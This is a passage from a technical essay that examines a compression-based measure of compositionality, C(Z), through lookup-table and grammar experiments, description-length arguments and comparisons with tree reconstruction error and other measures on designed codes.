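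Elmoznino and colleagues could answer that compositionality concerns how much of a representation's variety comes from combination. If the words are more complex and the combinations are the same, combination accounts for a smaller share. The idea is coherent, but in their formula the share also depends on the sample. Without noise, if every word vector is made ten times as long, sampling ten times as many rows restores the old score. The score therefore depends on the data set as much as on the rule that produced it, because it reflects how often the sample reuses each table entry.

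One-word sentences raise the opposite problem, because the intuition is hard to dispute but the score doesn't fully match it. A representation without parts should presumably score 1, the minimum of C(Z), but with the default settings and no noise, one-word sentences score 1.6. The table holds ten vectors of 64 numbers, and each vector describes about 100 of the 1,000 rows, so knowing the sentences makes the description much shorter even though no sentence combines words.

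More rows make this worse. With 100,000 rows, the same ten random points would score about 61, compared with 1.6 for the original sample, even though the representation still has no parts. The score rises because naming a point for every row takes more information as rows are added, while the table stays the same size. Noise limits the increase. With the listed noise, one-word sentences score 1.02 with 1,000 rows and 1.03 with 100,000. Real activations are rarely as clean as ten exact points, so the problem may seldom matter in practice, but the definition has no exception for clean data. The newer definition, from the 2026 paper by Elmoznino and colleagues, avoids the problem because extra rows of the same kind add nothing to its score.

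### Could the sweeps have gone against the definition?

The direction of three trends follows from the definition of C(Z). For any positive values of the other settings, longer sentences raise the numerator and shrink the table, more dimensions enlarge the denominator, and larger chunks enlarge the table. Once Elmoznino and colleagues chose to use the known description lengths of the generating program, no run could have reversed these trends. The ten seeds add little, since they change only the random numbers in the table and the noise. Without noise, the description length of the default table varies by about 2% across seeds.

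The test can look circular. Under the definition, a representation is compositional when informative sentences go with a short lookup table, and the experiment changes the table's length and finds that the score changes too. The intuition about dimensions is also stated in the definition's terms, since it distinguishes between expressiveness that comes from complex words and expressiveness that comes from combining words. A reader who didn't already think in those terms might have had no opinion about the effect of dimensions.

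Elmoznino and colleagues can reply that agreement with intuition is what they require of a definition. In the blog post that introduced the newer definition, Elmoznino (2025) says the purpose of defining something is "to include all positive cases while leaving out all negative ones". On this account, the outcome of a sweep need not be uncertain. A definition is a proposal, and the normal way to assess it is to work out its consequences and compare them with clear cases. Deriving the consequences by algebra is better still, because they then hold for every setting, not only those in the sweep.

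This reply is sound but limited. Topographic similarity shows that a measure can fail the comparison with intuition, since its trends also follow from algebra and several of them go against the stated expectations. But the reply makes the case for the definition depend on the intuitions, while the computer runs confirm that the software matches the formula. The people who wrote the definition also supplied the intuitions, and they didn't ask anyone else to rank the representations.

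The vocabulary sweep comes closest to a test that C(Z) could have failed. The definition alone doesn't imply that the best vocabulary grows with sentence length, and without noise, the predicted best vocabulary is three words at every length. That prediction would have counted against C(Z) by the standards of the paper that introduced it. The appendix result is therefore informative, though it partly reflects the amount of noise in the program.

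Elmoznino and colleagues didn't vary the number of rows or the rounding step, which would have been harder tests than the four settings they did vary. Most people would probably say that sampling more rows from the same program doesn't make a representation more compositional. Yet without noise, going from 1,000 rows to 10,000 raises the default score from 154 to about 1,530. With the listed noise, it stays at 1.41. Storing the same noisy values to the nearest 0.001 instead of 0.01 lowers the default score from 1.41 to about 1.15, because the extra digits are mostly noise that can't be predicted from the sentences.

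## What happens when a grammar combines the parts?

In the lookup-table program, a row is the word vectors laid end to end, which is a poor model of nested structure. The phrase "scared cats" would fill the first two slots of the row for "scared cats run" and the last two slots of the row for "dogs chase scared cats", and neither row would contain a vector for the phrase as a unit. Elmoznino and colleagues doubt that such tables resemble the representations in brains or deep networks. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *language of thought* hypothesis, which holds that thoughts have a nested structure much like that of sentences. Their second synthetic test therefore uses a grammar to build each row.

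### From a sentence to one vector

A *context-free grammar* has types, such as noun and verb, and *production rules*, which in this test specify which two types can join and what type results. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its two types wherever they occur, whatever the surrounding words. The researchers' example, "scared cats run", needs two rules:

- adjective + noun → noun phrase
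- noun phrase + verb → verb phrase

Most textbooks would call the result of the second rule a sentence. A *parse tree* shows the order of the joins. Its leaves are the three words, "scared cats" is a node above two of them, and the whole sentence is the root.

The program turns the tree into numbers by giving each word a vector and each rule a matrix. At every node, it puts the two children's vectors end to end and multiplies the combined vector by the matrix of the rule that joins the children. The result is as long as one child's vector, so it can serve as a child's vector at the node above. The vector at the root becomes the row.

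In a toy version with one number per word, let "scared" be 2, "cats" 3 and "run" 5. If the first rule has weights 0.5 and 1, the noun phrase "scared cats" is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If the second rule has weights 2 and −1, the sentence "scared cats run" is 2 × 4 − 1 × 5 = 3.

Replacing "scared" with an adjective whose number is 4 raises the result by 2, whichever noun and verb follow. The same holds for full vectors. A word's contribution depends on its place in the tree and the types of the words around it, but not on which words they are. "Good" would therefore contribute the same thing to "good cook" and "good climber", so the grammar is less context-dependent than English.

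### The generator and its rules

With the default settings, the program works as follows:

1. It divides 100 words evenly among five types and gives each word a random vector of ten numbers.
2. It writes 1,000 sentences of 16 words. The first word has type 1 or 2, and each later word has a type one or two places further on, returning to type 1 after type 5. All permitted words are equally likely.
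3. It parses each sentence using Lark, a library for the Python programming language.
4. It calculates the vectors from the leaves up to the root, using a random matrix for each rule.
5. It adds a little noise to the root vector, as in the lookup-table test.

The grammar joins words into level-1 phrases, level-1 phrases into level-2 phrases, and so on. Its *depth* is the number of levels that have their own phrase types, and its *width* is the number of phrase types at each level. Top-level phrases can keep joining into larger phrases of the same level, so even a shallow grammar can cover a long sentence.

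The default width is 3 and the default depth is 2. Each ordered pair of types at a level has its own rule, which gives 5² = 25 rules for pairs of words, 3² = 9 for pairs of level-1 phrases and 9 for pairs of level-2 phrases. The total is 43 rules, or 25 + depth × width² in general.

Many of these rules never apply. Each word type can precede only two others, so only ten of the 25 possible pairs of word types occur.

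The shallower grammars are also ambiguous. At depth 2, a 16-word sentence has four level-2 phrases, which can join in five orders. At depth 1, it has eight level-1 phrases and 429 possible orders. At depths 3 and 4, only one tree is possible. Different orders generally give different root vectors, so the representation depends on which tree the parser returns. Lark's *Main Features* lists a parser that handles any context-free grammar and can store ambiguous ones, but Elmoznino and colleagues don't say how they chose among the trees.

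### What the grammar costs

C(Z) compares the number of bits needed to describe the sentences with the number needed to interpret them. The semantics function f now contains the word vectors and the rule matrices. Each matrix turns 20 numbers into ten, so it has 200 entries. At 8.69 bits per entry, as in the lookup table, one rule takes about 1,740 bits. The totals below follow from the paper's formulas and settings, but the paper doesn't report them.

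| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Word types and permitted transitions | 100 × log₂5 + 5 × 6 | 262 |
| Sentences | 16,000 × log₂40 | 85,150 |
| Word vectors | 100 × 10 × 8.69 | 8,690 |
| Rules | 43 × 200 × 8.69 | 74,730 |

The 40 in the second line is the number of words permitted at each position, two types with 20 words each. Without noise, the score is

C(Z) ≈ 1 + (262 + 85,150) / (8,690 + 74,730) ≈ 2.02

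The listed noise lowers it to about 1.8. Noise corrections make up about a fifth of the denominator here, compared with more than 99% in the default lookup table. This test therefore shows much more clearly how C(Z) responds to the complexity of f.

The formula leaves out the parser and the list of which type each rule produces. The researchers justify omitting the parser by saying that its size also grows with the number of rules. Omitting the list hardly matters, because naming one of four phrase types takes only 2 bits, compared with 1,740 for a matrix.

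### Wider and deeper grammars

Elmoznino and colleagues varied width and depth separately from 1 to 4, with ten random seeds at each value. They expected compositionality to fall as the grammar became more complex, and C(Z) fell in both sweeps. The table gives the calculated scores.

| Width | Depth | Rules in the formula | Most that can apply | C(Z) without noise | C(Z) with the listed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
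| 1 | 2 | 27 | 12 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 33 | 18 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 43 | 28 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 57 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 34 | 19 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 52 | 37 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 61 | 37 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The score falls at the last step of the depth sweep only because the formula counts rules that cannot apply. At depth 4, a 16-word sentence has a single level-4 phrase, so the nine rules for joining level-4 phrases are never used, and the number of rules that can apply stays at 37.

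Topographic similarity followed the expected trend only loosely and varied much more between random draws from the same grammar. One likely reason is that words can differ greatly in their influence on the row. Multiplying a word's vector by one more random matrix makes its squared contribution about ten times as large on average. If a depth-2 tree adds its level-2 phrases one at a time, words in the first two phrases pass through five matrices and words in the last pass through three. Changing a word in the first two phrases then moves the row about 100 times as far, in squared distance, as changing a word in the last. A sentence distance that counts differing words is the same for both changes. This distance also varies very little between pairs of sentences, as in the lookup table with 100 words.

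C(Z) is steady across seeds because it is calculated from the description lengths of the known program, which hardly change with a new seed, as in the lookup-table test. Topographic similarity is calculated from the sentences and rows alone. An estimate of C(Z) under the same conditions might be noisy too, so its steadiness here is not evidence that it is the better measure.

### Do more rules make a language less compositional?

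The researchers base their expectation on English, which can express unlimited ideas with relatively few rules and words. They are clearly right in the extreme case, because a grammar with a separate rule for every sentence would just be a list of idioms. If two grammars cover the same sentences, it is also reasonable to say that the one with fewer rules treats them more uniformly.

The classical principle does not make this distinction. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain that formal semantics requires each rule for joining expressions to have a matching operation on their meanings. Every rule here has its matrix, so all seven grammars in the table fully satisfy the principle. On the classical view, one could say that the grammar with 61 rules is as compositional as the one with 27, only less economical.

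A bigger limitation is that the sweeps leave out half of the reasoning about English. The vocabulary and permitted transitions stay fixed, so all the grammars allow the same sentences. Each added rule makes the program longer without letting it express anything new. In a natural language, a new rule usually makes new sentences possible. The rule for relative clauses, for instance, lets English speakers say "the cat that the dog chased".

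At the default settings without noise, one more rule leaves C(Z) unchanged if it adds about 1.8 bits of information to each 16-word sentence, and raises C(Z) if it adds more.

A simple comparison, which the paper doesn't include, shows that adding rules to a grammar can either lower or raise the score. The first grammar has only the ten word-pair rules that can apply. The second permits all 25 pairs of word types by adding the 15 missing rules. Every position then has 100 possible words instead of 40, so the sentences carry 25% more information, but f becomes 45% longer. Without noise, the score falls from 2.5 to 2.3. With the listed noise and 10,000 sentences instead of 1,000, it rises from 4.3 to 4.7. The definition therefore doesn't imply that richer grammars are less compositional, even though every step in the published sweeps suggests that they are.

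Researchers can also generate the sentences from the grammar itself. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (2026) does this to study how many training sentences a network needs. In one experiment, the number of rules of one kind grows in proportion to the vocabulary. Building representations from such grammars would test whether a rule raises C(Z) because of the sentences it makes possible.

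The newer definition is less one-sided about rules. In the 2026 paper, Elmoznino and colleagues note that a program library with very few components offers "little material to compose", although a large library isn't necessarily compositional either. Selecting their evolved strings for compositional structure also produced deeper grammars, which seems to contradict the depth sweep, but "depth" means something different in each case. For the strings it is the number of rules nested inside one another, while for the synthetic grammars it is the number of levels that need their own rules. Every parse tree in the sweeps has 15 joins, whatever the grammar's depth.

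### What the sweeps show about modularity

Elmoznino and colleagues also use these results to support a claim about *modularity*, the division of a function into independent, reusable components. A modular f is short because it defines each component only once, so modularity should increase C(Z). In this experiment, each production rule is a module.

The sweeps fit the claim in one respect, since C(Z) falls as the average reuse of a module falls. The 1,000 sentences contain 15,000 joins, so a grammar with 27 rules uses each rule about 560 times on average, and a grammar with 61 rules uses each about 250 times.

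However, all the grammars are modular, so the sweeps never compare a modular function with a non-modular one. They show that additional modules require more bits when they add nothing to what the sentences can express. A test of modularity's benefit would have to keep the types and trees the same but remove the reuse of rules. Suppose each of the 15 joins had its own set of matrices, so that the rule for an adjective and a noun at the start of a sentence had a different matrix from the same rule at the end. Eight joins combine words, four combine level-1 phrases and three combine level-2 phrases, so f would need 8 × 25 + 4 × 9 + 3 × 9 = 263 matrices instead of 43. Without noise, C(Z) would fall from 2.02 to 1.18. This calculation supports the claim more directly than the published sweeps do, because the sentences stay the same and only the reuse of rules changes.

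## Are the "known" description lengths the true ones?

Elmoznino and colleagues calculate every value of C(Z) in the two synthetic tests by adding up the lengths of the generating program's parts. They say that because they know the program, they know the terms "needed to compute C(Z) exactly". But the definition refers to the shortest program that produces the representation, and the generating program may be longer. Suppose someone fills a book with random numbers and copies out one page. Adding up the parts of that process would count the whole book, even though describing the result requires only the numbers on that page.

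A known program shows only that K(Z) is no greater than the program's length. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) say there is generally no way to certify that a shorter description doesn't exist. C(Z) divides one length by another, so if both may be overestimates, the ratio could be too high or too low.

The calculations below follow from the published formulas and settings, but they don't appear in the papers.

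### Where the claim holds

For the default lookup table with the listed noise, the generating program takes about 183,000 bits, and the shortest program is probably not much shorter. The word vectors, sentences and noise are all random draws, which almost never compress, and anyone with the finished table, Z, can recover them. Each row of Z divides into 16 groups of four numbers, and across all rows these groups form ten tight clusters, one for each word. The centre of a cluster gives the word's vector, and the remainder is noise. A much shorter program for Z would therefore also compress the random draws.

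Only the order of the words in the vocabulary can't be recovered. Ten words have 10! possible orders, so this accounts for about 22 bits. The procedure for working backwards adds a fixed amount, regardless of the number of rows.

This argument treats the draws as truly random. In practice they come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes its output from a short seed, so the script and its seed are also a program that outputs Z. A script of 5,000 characters takes 40,000 bits, far fewer than 183,000. On a literal reading of the definition, the known lengths are much too high even here.

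Ignoring this is reasonable, since no practical compressor would discover the seed, but short programs behind random-looking data can sometimes be found. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) describes a search system that recovered programs for thousands of number sequences. One is a 74.5-bit program that generates the first 500 binary digits of the centre column of Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a line of cells that produces a chaotic pattern.

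### A table longer than the data

The claim fails when the generating program contains parts that do not affect Z. In the chunk-size sweep, for example, the lookup table for chunks of four has 10,000 entries of 16 numbers each, which take about 1.39 million bits. The representation itself has only 64,000 numbers, which take about 556,000 bits to list directly.

Most of the table is never used. A thousand sentences with four chunks each use at most 4,000 entries, and because some chunks recur, the expected number of different entries is about 3,300. The remaining entries, roughly 6,700, correspond to the book's uncopied pages.

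The next table compares the lengths of four programs for this representation, in thousands of bits. The last program stores only the roughly 620 chunks that occur at least twice and lists the others as they occur.

| Program | Length without noise | C(Z) | Length with the listed noise | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, as published | 1,444 | 1.04 | 1,573 | 1.03 |
| Only the entries used | 521 | 1.11 | 650 | 1.09 |
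| Direct listing | 556 | 1.00 | 556 | 1.00 |
| Only repeated chunks stored | 474 | 1.03 | 517 | 1.03 |

The published length is about three times that of the shortest program in the table, yet the published score is almost the same. This is partly luck, because two large errors nearly cancel. The score also stays low whenever a table adds more to the description than it saves, because the best program then makes little use of sentences. Knowing the sentences hardly shortens the description, so the ratio is close to 1. All four programs score well below the result for chunks of two, which is 8.6 without noise and 1.39 with it. The published trend therefore still holds, although the lengths behind it are wrong.

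The settings list every chunk size from 1 to 16 that divides the sentence evenly, including 8 and 16. At 16, each possible sentence has its own entry, so the table would contain 6.4 × 10¹⁷ numbers. The published algorithm builds the whole table before it produces any rows, which no computer could do at that size, so either the sweep stopped before 16 or the code differed from the published algorithm. The correct C(Z) at 16 would still be 1, because the thousand rows would almost certainly be unrelated random vectors, which have no shorter description than a direct listing.

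### The grammar test is less secure

In the grammar test, the published scores are well above 1, so a direct listing would change them much more. Each row has only ten numbers, but they are large because every join multiplies the vectors by another random matrix. If the rows are rounded to the nearest 0.01, like the word vectors and matrices, listing all 1,000 rows takes between 173,000 and 185,000 bits, depending on the parse trees. The published program for the default grammar takes about 189,000 bits with noise.

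For the default grammar, removing the rules that can never apply shortens the program to about 163,000 bits, so it is again shorter than the listing. The score is then 2.1 instead of the 1.8 given by the published formula. For the widest grammar, the program takes about 187,000 bits even without those rules, so the listing is shorter and the score falls from 1.7 to 1. The same happens at depths 3 and 4, where the program takes about 179,000 bits and the listing takes 173,000.

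C(Z) would still fall as the grammar grows, as the researchers expected, but suddenly, from about 2 to 1, rather than gradually. The drop depends on the sample size as much as on the grammar. With 2,000 rows instead of 1,000, even the untrimmed program would be shorter than the listing for every grammar in the sweeps. Keeping more decimal places in the rows would also lengthen the listing relative to the program, because the listing has to record the extra digits and the program calculates them.

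### The same length, a different score

Even an exact value for K(Z) wouldn't determine C(Z), because a program can record fine detail either as corrections or as extra words. The noise in the default lookup table takes about 130,000 bits, which the published calculation counts as corrections. If a program instead wrote each noise value as an extra word and had f add it to the row, the total length would hardly change, but the score would rise from 1.41 to about 526, because those bits would now belong to the sentences.

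Any difference in length between the two programs comes from a few instructions, and a different programming language could reverse it. A tie-breaking rule would solve the problem, such as selecting the program with the shortest sentences among those of nearly equal length. The 2026 definition already has such a rule, which selects the simplest model when several give equally short descriptions. The synthetic tests of C(Z) avoid the ambiguity because the experimenters decided in advance what counts as a word and what counts as noise.

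### What happens as the sample grows

More rows bring the "known" lengths closer to the true ones. In the lookup-table program with chunks of four and the listed noise, using the full table gives a shorter description than a direct listing once there are about 3,700 rows. With 10,000 rows, the sentences use about 98% of the table's entries. But adding rows also makes it harder to distinguish an orderly table from an arbitrary one using the score.

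The table has a fixed cost, while every extra row needs a new sentence and new corrections. If T stands for the table's length in bits and b, as before, for the bits of correction per number, the score for N rows is

C(Z) ≈ 1 + N·M·log₂K / (T + b·N·D)

As N grows, T becomes negligible, and with noise the score approaches

1 + M·log₂K / (b·D)

This limit has no term for the semantics function, so with the default settings it is 1.41 whether each word has its own vector or each group of four words has an unrelated one. The next table gives scores from the published formula.

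| Rows | Single words, with noise | Chunks of four, with noise | Single words, no noise | Chunks of four, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 154 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1,530 | 1.38 |
| 100,000 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 15,300 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 153,000 | 39 |

Without noise, b is zero and both scores grow without limit as the sample grows. The orderly representation still scores far higher at any given sample size, but a score can no longer be interpreted without knowing the sample size. A million rows built from chunks of four score 39, while a thousand rows built from chunks of two score 8.6, even though the chunks of two depend less on context.

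Elmoznino and colleagues could reply that the table really does compress the data. With a million rows, each of its 10,000 entries is used about 400 times, and the reuse of parts is central to their idea of compositionality. But the reused parts here are whole chunks, and a language doesn't become more compositional when people use the same idioms more often. In their 2026 paper, they make a similar point about algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits saved by compressing two objects together instead of separately. Two objects can share information in this sense merely because the second is more data with the same structure as the first. C(Z) can likewise rise merely because there is more data with the same structure.

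Anyone comparing two network layers should therefore use the same number of inputs and the same rounding of activations for both. These controls aren't enough if the noise differs, because the limit depends on b, or if the samples are very large, because two quite different semantics functions can then receive the same score. Reporting the length of the semantics function separately would be more informative. In the example, that length is about 350 bits for single words and 1.39 million bits for chunks of four, regardless of the number of rows.

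### How far the researchers' assumptions help

Elmoznino and colleagues discuss two objections to measuring description length. One is that the length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, and they add that this constant is small if neither language has special commands for the object.

This answer shows that K is a stable quantity, but it doesn't show that the generating program attains it. A constant that hardly affects a length can also greatly change a ratio with a small denominator. For the default lookup table without noise, the denominator is only 348 bits. If the instructions for looking up and joining the vectors take 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of code, C(Z) falls from 154 to 40. With the listed noise, the same instructions leave C(Z) at 1.41, and they change the default grammar's C(Z) by only about 0.01. The noiseless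 lookup table is a reason to check the 2026 paper's explicit assumption that the differences of interest are large enough for such overheads not to matter.

The other objection is that the shortest program may not have the assumed form. The researchers defend this form as suitable for representations that resemble symbolic thought. One could use the same assumption to exclude the script with its random seed, because such a script contains no information about parts or how they combine.

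Even among programs of the assumed form, the one that generated the data isn't always the shortest. The shorter programs in the chunk-size example also have this form. In a direct listing, every sentence is the same single word, f predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number, and the corrections supply the rest. The program that stores only repeated chunks uses one word for each stored chunk and one extra word that means "not stored".

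### Hiding the program

In a stronger test, a researcher would generate representations from several known programs and give an estimator only the resulting tables, without the vocabulary size, sentence length or amount of noise. The estimator would have to infer the sentences and the semantics function. The researcher could then check whether it recovered the original sentences, ignoring differences in the names and order of the words, and whether its estimates of C(Z) ranked the representations correctly.

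The set should include pure noise and tables too large for their samples, cases where the estimator should discard the original sentences. If the estimator found a shorter program than the known one, that would show the known lengths were wrong.

An estimator can be useful without finding the shortest program. Silva accepts a program if it is shorter than the observed part of a sequence and correctly predicts a part hidden during the search. The system found such programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences (61%). Many candidates were duplicates, and the successes covered 606 of 2,095 distinct targets (29%). The published program for chunks of four would fail the first condition with 1,000 rows because it is longer than the data. Silva's sequences also contain no noise, so finding the program behind a table of activations would be harder.

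Silva proves that the search can also require a lot of computation. Many methods evaluate a candidate program only by a score for how much of the data it reproduces. If several parts of the program must change together before the score improves, the number of candidates to try can grow exponentially with the number of those parts.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, come closer to the test described here, but they hide only the semantics function. They gave language models all 16 input–output pairs of a hidden function and asked for a Python program that reproduced them. Each input was a string of four symbols, and each output was a grid of 16 points. Each symbol controlled four points, arranged in a row, a square block, a column or a random scatter, depending on the task version.

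Xu and colleagues converted each program into a table of rules and scored it from 0 (a list of all 16 pairs) to 100 (the shortest possible set of rules). Wrong outputs lowered the score. The hidden function was equally compositional in all four versions, because each symbol controlled its own four points independently of the others, but the models' scores differed greatly. The table gives averages over 30 functions per layout for two of the better models.

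| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93 | 43 | 30 | 10 |

For the random layout, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct, but their rule tables had an average size of 318. The shortest set of rules has size 40 and a list of all the pairs has size 320, so the model had in effect listed the pairs. Someone who used these programs to measure the hidden function would conclude that scattering the points destroyed its compositionality, when it only made the rule harder to find. The models date from 2025, so these results aren't evidence of what current ones can do, but any estimator that misses a rule will make the same kind of error.

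An estimator could also succeed for the wrong reason. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) asked models to compress data by writing programs that output it. Models trained on automatically generated pairs of programs and sequences compressed similar synthetic data better than existing methods, but real audio, text and DNA remained very difficult for the models tested. Similarly, an estimator of C(Z) trained on thousands of lookup tables might recognise a new lookup table but be unable to find other kinds of structure. A fair test would therefore hide the type of program as well as its settings, for example by giving an estimator trained on lookup tables a representation built with a grammar.

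## Which measures recognise designed codes that follow more complex rules?

A measure of compositionality should distinguish codes that follow a complicated rule from codes that follow no rule. Korbak and colleagues wrote their nine codes to test this. Of the seven measures they tried, only tree reconstruction error (TRE) gave high scores to all the codes with complex rules. But this result depends on details of the set-up, and a small change to one of the codes makes TRE fail on it completely.

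### Nine codes for coloured shapes

Korbak and colleagues call a code *trivially compositional* if the meaning of a message is the overlap of its symbols' meanings. "Blue circle" works this way, since it refers to the things that are both blue and circles. "Biggest apple" doesn't, because what counts as "biggest" depends on which things are being compared. They call codes with more complex rules like this *non-trivially compositional*.

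Seven of the nine codes assign a two-symbol message to each of 625 objects, one for each combination of 25 colours and 25 shapes. In the table, d₁ is the number of an object's colour and d₂ is the number of its shape, both counted from 0.

| Code | How it forms a message | Intended status |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol per attribute | One symbol names the colour and another names the shape | Trivial |
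| Order-sensitive | Colours and shapes share symbols, so *d* means "blue" in first place and "square" in second | Complex |
| Negation | There are only two shapes: *x* means "box" and *!x* means "not a box", so a blue circle is *a!x* | Complex |
| Context-sensitive | The message gives the colour, the shape or both, depending on what the listener needs | Complex |
| Entangled | The symbols stand for d₁ − d₂ and d₁ + d₂, each reduced by a modulus | Complex |
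| Rotated | The symbols stand for the same difference and sum, without a modulus | Complex |
| Diagonal | One symbol stands for d₁ + d₂, the other for d₂ or n − d₁, whichever is smaller, where n is the highest colour number | Complex |
| Holistic | Each object gets its own randomly chosen pair of symbols | No rule |
| Random | Each symbol is an independent random draw, so two objects can share a message | No rule |

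The diagonal code imitates phrases such as "low brightness", where one word gives an intensity and the other a property. The entangled code comes from *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020), where it is an example of a language that is *not* compositional. Kharitonov and Baroni consider the classical principle of compositionality "so general as to be vacuous" for their purposes and replace it with *naïve compositionality*, which requires each symbol to refer to one attribute value regardless of the symbols around it. Korbak and colleagues agree that the entangled code fails this requirement but still count it as compositional.

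### What the measures count

*Positional disentanglement* measures whether each position in a message carries information about only one attribute. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, define it using mutual information, I, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another. Each position gets the score

[I(symbol; best attribute) − I(symbol; second-best attribute)] / H(symbol)

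where H is the average number of bits needed to describe the symbol in that position. The measure is the average over positions, and its maximum is 1.

*Bag-of-symbols disentanglement* applies the same formula to the number of times each symbol occurs in a message, ignoring its position. The order-sensitive code scores 1 for positional disentanglement but 0 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement, because if we know only that a message contains a *d*, "blue" and "square" are equally likely.

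Chaabouni and colleagues illustrated the differences between measures with three miniature languages for objects with two attributes of four values each. Topographic similarity, which correlates distances between objects with distances between messages, gave the three languages similar scores.

| Miniature language | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
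|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

The measures also gave inconsistent results for languages that networks had developed. Across all successful training runs, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement was only 0.08.

Korbak and colleagues used these three measures as well as TRE and three others. *Context independence* finds the symbol that best indicates each attribute value, multiplies the probability of the symbol given the value by the probability of the value given the symbol, and averages the results. *Conflict count* matches each position with an attribute, finds the main meaning of every symbol there, and counts the exceptions. It needs as many symbols per message as there are attributes, so it is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive codes. For *generalisation*, they trained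 a network to decode the messages for 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest.

### The entangled code on five colours and five shapes

A version with five colours and five shapes is small enough to work through by hand. The scores below follow from the published definitions but don't appear in the papers. The first symbol is (d₁ − d₂) mod 5 and the second is (d₁ + d₂) mod 5, where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5, so −1 becomes 4.

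| | Shape 0 | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 0 | 00 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 14 |
| Colour 1 | 11 | 02 | 43 | 34 | 20 |
| Colour 2 | 22 | 13 | 04 | 40 | 31 |
| Colour 3 | 33 | 24 | 10 | 01 | 42 |
| Colour 4 | 44 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 03 |

All 25 messages are different, and a listener can decode them with two short formulas. The colour is 3 × (first + second) mod 5, and the shape is 3 × (second − first) mod 5. For the message 20, the formulas give colour 6 mod 5 = 1 and shape −6 mod 5 = 4, which matches the table.

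A single symbol, however, gives no information about either attribute. In every row and every column, each of the five digits appears exactly once in first place and once in second place. All the mutual information terms are therefore zero, and so is positional disentanglement. The conflict count is 40 out of 50 symbols, because each digit in each position occurs with five different values of the matching attribute and only one of them can be its main meaning.

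Topographic similarity is even less favourable. The 25 objects form 300 pairs:

- 100 pairs differ in one attribute, and their messages always differ in both symbols.
- 100 pairs differ in both attributes, but their messages differ in only one symbol.
- 100 pairs differ in both attributes and in both symbols.

Both lists of distances have a mean of 5/3 and a variance of 2/9. Their covariance is −1/9, so the correlation is −0.5. If the number of values n is odd and the modulus is also n, the same calculation gives a correlation of −2/(n − 1), which is −0.08 for 25 values and −0.07 for the 31 values that Kharitonov and Baroni used. This correlation therefore makes a larger code of this type almost indistinguishable from a random one.

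A poorly chosen modulus gives different objects the same message. Korbak and colleagues give a formula with modulus 10 for attributes numbered from 0 to 10, under which objects (0, 0) and (5, 5) both get the message 00. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, modulus 10 would leave only 50 messages for 625 objects. Their printed example avoids the problem because it has only five colours and five shapes, so the differences run from −4 to 4 and the sums from 0 to 8. Modulus 10 keeps the differences distinct from one another, and the sums too, so the example is the rotated code with the symbols renamed.

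### How tree reconstruction error works

Andreas designed TRE for cases where a researcher already has a description of each input, such as "blue circle", and wants to know whether a system's representations reflect it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a distance δ between representations that is zero only when they are identical.
2. Choose a combining function ∗, which turns two vectors into one.
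3. Give every part, such as "blue" or "circle", a vector η of adjustable numbers.
4. Approximate each input's representation by combining the vectors of its parts. If the description is nested, start with the innermost parts.
5. Adjust the vectors to make the total distance between the approximations and the true representations as small as possible.

In symbols, the approximation f̂ follows the rules

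f̂(part i) = ηᵢ and f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) ∗ f̂(d′)

and the best vectors minimise Σ δ(f(x), f̂(d)), where d is the description of input x. The distance that remains for one input is its TRE, and the average over all inputs is the TRE of the data set. A lower value means a more compositional system.

This error is zero for every input exactly when Montague's equation holds. If the equation holds for the chosen function ∗, the parts' true representations can serve as the vectors, and every approximation is perfect. Conversely, if every approximation is perfect, each representation equals its parts' representations joined by ∗, as the equation requires.

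How meaningful the result is depends on the choice of ∗. If ∗ can be any function, it can list the system's output for every combination, which brings the error to zero even for a holistic code. Andreas therefore considers committing in advance to a restricted class of functions "essentially inevitable".

A code that gives every object the same message also has zero error, because a constant message is easy to rebuild from parts. When Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks on a communication game, many of the languages with low TRE came from trivial strategies, such as always sending the same message. Languages with lower TRE tended to perform worse in the game.

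The score also depends on the description the researcher supplies. If the researcher describes the objects in the five-by-five example by d₁ − d₂ and d₁ + d₂ (mod 5) instead of by colour and shape, the entangled code has one symbol for each attribute and the regular code becomes entangled. Kharitonov and Baroni make the same point with a task in which the listener has to report the difference and the sum, which their entangled language already contains.

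### Why TRE recognised the six complex codes

In the version of TRE that Korbak and colleagues used, the combined vector gives every possible symbol a score in every position of the message. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities, and the error is the number of bits needed to encode the correct symbols under those probabilities (the cross-entropy). They tried three combining functions:

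- The additive function adds the two vectors.
- The linear function multiplies each vector by an adjustable matrix and then adds them.
- The neural function passes both vectors through a small network with 50 hidden units.

With the linear function, TRE scored all six complex codes high and the holistic and random codes low. The other measures recognised only the simplest of the complex codes, such as negation and order-sensitivity. The network trained to test generalisation did poorly on five of the six complex codes, which Korbak and colleagues suggest may reflect its limited capacity.

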